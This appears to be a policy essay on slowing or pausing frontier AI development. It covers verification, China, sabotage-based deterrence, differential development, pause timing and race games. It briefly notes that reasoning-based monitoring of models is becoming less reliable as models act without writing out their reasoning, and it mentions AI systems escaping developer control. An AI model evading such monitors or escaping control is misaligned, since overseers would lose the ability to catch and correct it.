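In June 2026, Anthropic explained why a pause in AI development would be harder to verify than limits on missiles. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips and electricity it uses have many other purposes, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead from those that paused. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Governments took decades to build the inspections and trust behind the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and Anthropic doubts there will be that much time for AI.

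The comparison with silos may be too pessimistic about the largest projects. Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. But a project that spread its training over many small sites would be much harder to find.

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein says that Anthropic left out the greatest obstacle, China. He thinks Beijing's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead, and that a global pause is impossible without Beijing. China's later agreement to a dialogue on advanced AI is at least weak evidence of interest in safeguards.

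American proposals also give Beijing reasons for suspicion. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief Dario Amodei argues that democracies should form a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries, and admits other countries that meet its standards. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban similarly penalized countries that stayed out. But a country could join the Protocol without changing its form of government, while Amodei's coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression. China's leaders are unlikely to accept that condition, so the chip ban would serve to hold China back rather than give it a reason to join.

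Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, questions the habit of considering a slowdown only from the American perspective. She argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is well placed to propose a mutual slowdown. This is a fair point about who could make the first offer, but President Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 suggests that such an offer might not succeed now.

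Vaynman and Volpe, who earlier explained why AI is a poor subject for arms control, propose a narrower agreement in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Leading states and companies would form a cartel that makes military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets. The cartel might make later limits on weapons easier to check, but it would do little about a civilian system that escaped its developer's control.

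### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that even if rival states will not agree to restraint, they can deter one another from racing to superintelligence. If a state saw a rival making a bid for dominance, it would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and then, if those failed, possibly by bombing data centres. Since each side would expect this, neither would make such a bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

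The two doctrines work differently. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards. Here, a state has to act before its rival finishes, so it must know that the project exists and roughly how close it is to success. If a project is worth *V* to its builder and costs *C*, and if rivals would detect it with probability *d* and then sabotage it with probability *k*, the builder gives up only when

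(1 − *dk*)*V* < *C*.

If a project were worth 100 and cost 20 (both invented figures), deterring it would require the chance of detection times the chance of successful sabotage, *dk*, to exceed 80%. A 90% chance of each would be just enough, at 81%. If rivals had only a 50% chance of detecting the project, even certain sabotage would not deter it.

Detection is doubtful because AI systems improve gradually. A spy might confirm that a data centre is training a large model without learning whether the result would be a better office assistant or a decisive weapon. States could also make detection and sabotage harder. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists protection, the threat of retaliation and reassurance as ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects. Hiding or fortifying data centres would protect them, but it would lower *d* and *k*, weakening the deterrence that Hendrycks,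 Schmidt and Wang want.

Covert sabotage carries less risk of war than an open strike because the victim may not know who did it, or may blame a software fault. But a government that does not know it has been punished does not learn which projects its rivals will not tolerate. An open strike would make this clear but could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest reducing that risk by agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres far from cities.

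Contributors to the collection disagree about how strong the motive for an attack would be. James Fearon expects that AGI will not enable a state to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block every missile, so a nuclear power would remain safe from invasion even if it lost the race. Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe and might attack because they fear a capability that nobody could build. Miles Brundage likewise warns that a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel compelled to strike first.

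Sarah Kreps thinks the riskiest time is the long period before AGI, when states must guess at each other's progress, so a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow one. Speed would shorten that period but leave less time to correct a wrong guess, and Brundage thinks speed already encourages companies to neglect safety. Greater openness would reduce the uncertainty without a faster race.

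Past cases give little support to a strategy of threatening to sabotage rival AGI projects. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programs under American pressure, when they risked losing American protection, but China has no such protection to lose. The attacks on nuclear facilities at Osirak and Natanz did not clearly delay the Iraqi and Iranian programs. Force makes more sense as a way to enforce a treaty. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow members to disrupt a prohibited project as a last resort. With a known compute limit, every government would know in advance what might provoke an attack, which it would not know from the threat of sabotage alone.

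Denying a rival chips is a milder way to impose restraint. In a paper on the state of the race in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid wasting it. Export controls could also make it easier for a developer to pause alone. If they lengthened its lead from three months to six, it could pause for twice as long without losing that lead. But they would also reduce some of the trust that a treaty requires.

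### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002) and returned to it in *Superintelligence* (2014). There he conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability if scientific and technological efforts continue. If so, nobody can permanently prevent a dangerous technology, but people may still be able to influence which technologies arrive first.

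*Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, develops the idea and describes protective technologies that make a risky technology safer, defend people against it, or replace it with a safer one. The earlier cases include all three kinds. Biologists weakened their laboratory bacteria, vaccines protect people against germs an enemy might spread, and manufacturers replaced CFCs. The Vela programme, which improved the detection of nuclear tests, adds a fourth kind.

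The strategy aims to shorten the time between a danger and its remedy. If a dangerous model were to arrive in 24 months and a reliable defence in 36, people would be exposed for a year. Delaying the model by six months and speeding up the defence by six would close the gap.

The calculation changes if the same research advances both the defence and the dangerous model. If it brings the defence forward by six months and the model forward by four, the gap shrinks by only two months. If it brings the model forward by eight months instead, the gap grows by two.

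Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI safety and capability advances are closely linked in practice, and gives two examples in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements steer a model's training, made early models better at following instructions and useful enough to sell. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions became possible only when OpenAI built models that reason in writing. This monitoring is already becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

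An experiment by Anthropic also suggests that more capable models can speed up safety research. Claude agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

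Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He writes that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to secure computer systems, stop rogue agents and invent new protections. He also warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness, and says that no laboratory has made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to continue at full speed for much longer. His employer, OpenAI, profits from smarter models, so his warning about the pace deserves more weight than his case for building them.

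Evidence from computer security suggests that defenders do not always need a smarter model. In the first weeks of its restricted release, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in important software. Anthropic reported that defenders then had more trouble repairing flaws than finding them. When repairs are the harder task, a smarter model may help attackers more than defenders unless it also speeds up repairs. Giving defenders early access to an existing model, and more time to make repairs, can prioritize protection without advancing the frontier.

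Some protective work, such as securing model weights, monitoring chips or repairing hospital software, also adds little to a model's capabilities. Research on how to shape a model's goals is harder to separate from general progress, yet it matters most if the main danger is losing control of AI. Differential development is therefore most promising for security and verification, and least certain for alignment.

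### Lost benefits and the timing of a pause

The most obvious drawback of slowing AI is that people would wait longer for its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Grace replies that narrower systems, such as ones designed for medicine, might provide many of these benefits without a general agent that pursues its own goals. Nobody knows how many of the benefits narrower systems could provide, and a treaty that broadly restricted AI research could slow those systems too.

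Bostrom, who helped make AI risk a serious subject, gives the case for speed more weight than many people worried about that risk do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers the interests of people who are already alive. Since they will all die without a major medical advance, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In many of his models, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

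A simplified calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Roughly 0.75% of people die each year, and anyone who dies during a delay misses whatever a successful superintelligence could offer. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Leaving out the value of ordinary life during the wait, a year's delay benefits people now alive if it lowers *p* by more than about

0.0075 × (1 − *p*).

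If *p* is 20%, the delay has to lower it by about 0.6 percentage points. The Indian Express reports that Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, waiting would easily meet this threshold. Further delay would stop meeting it once safety research had slowed so much that another year made almost no difference. Someone who also cares about future generations would wait much longer, because extinction would prevent them from ever living.

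Bostrom and Barnett disagree about when AGI development should stop. Bostrom favors a late pause, once the system exists, so that researchers can study it instead of guessing about it. Grace lists a similar argument among those she considers plausible but unsettled. Barnett wants governments to stop before anyone trains such a system, because afterwards someone could copy or steal it. The disagreement depends largely on security, since a late pause is useful only if the developer can protect the weights from theft. The developer must also resist the temptation to use the model and have a long enough lead over competitors to wait.

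Another objection is that any delay would be too short to matter. Grace answers that even one year gives researchers more time and lets governments and public opinion change. She also rejects the worry that regulators know too little about AI to slow it, since regulators often slow things down without understanding them. She is right, as American nuclear power shows, but clumsy rules could also slow safety research.

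### Who wins if others continue?

Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. Factories, energy and alliances also affect military power. These questions are worth asking because the present gap is closer to seven months than three years. A small gap could still matter if AI began to improve itself quickly, but then the leader might not control the result.

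Grace uses simple games to show that a race does not always reward racing. In one of them, two players decide whether to build AI at a cost of 1. If either builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything, which costs each of them 10. If they survive, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. The first player's average results are:

| | Second player holds back | Second player builds |
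|---|---|---|
| First player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| First player builds | −1 | −6 |

As in the trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*, each player should do whatever the other does. With the same payoffs, building is always better if the risk of disaster is below 45%, and never better if it is above 90%.

Counting extinction as a loss of 100 instead of 10 lowers the first threshold to about 8%, but the second stays at 90%. Once one player builds, the danger exists whatever the other does, so holding back only gives away the prize. Greater fear of extinction makes mutual restraint more attractive, but it doesn't make it sensible to hold back against a rival who is certain to continue. This is a strong reason to invest in verification. The game assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If racing instead makes both sides careless, holding back becomes more attractive.

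In a more detailed model, Grace lets the players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one case, the best choice is to put all effort into safety even though the opponent is racing and will certainly win. Unaligned AGI carries only a 7% risk of doom in this case, but half of each player's safety work also protects the other. Grace calls her models flawed, and this result depends on the winner using the loser's research. Still, it shows that a developer can reduce the danger without being first.

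### Concentrated power

Restraint can give too much power to whoever administers it. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think an unrestricted race creates more. The treaty's executive council would begin with two governments, which could use their control over chips to hold back other countries' industries as well as stop dangerous projects. A ban on large training runs could also protect the companies that already own the best models.

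Leaving the decision to companies has the same drawback. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and wants checks on both. One of his examples is an army of drones that would obey unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse.

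An unrestricted race could concentrate power even more, since the winner might gain a decisive advantage that nobody had authorised. A treaty at least allows its members to limit the inspectors' powers in advance. They could confine inspections to large groups of chips, require the council to renew the restrictions regularly, and let countries outside the council challenge its decisions. The draft treaty lets the council admit more states but keeps it small so that it can change the rules quickly. This would help it respond to better training methods, but would leave most countries without a vote on technology that affects them.
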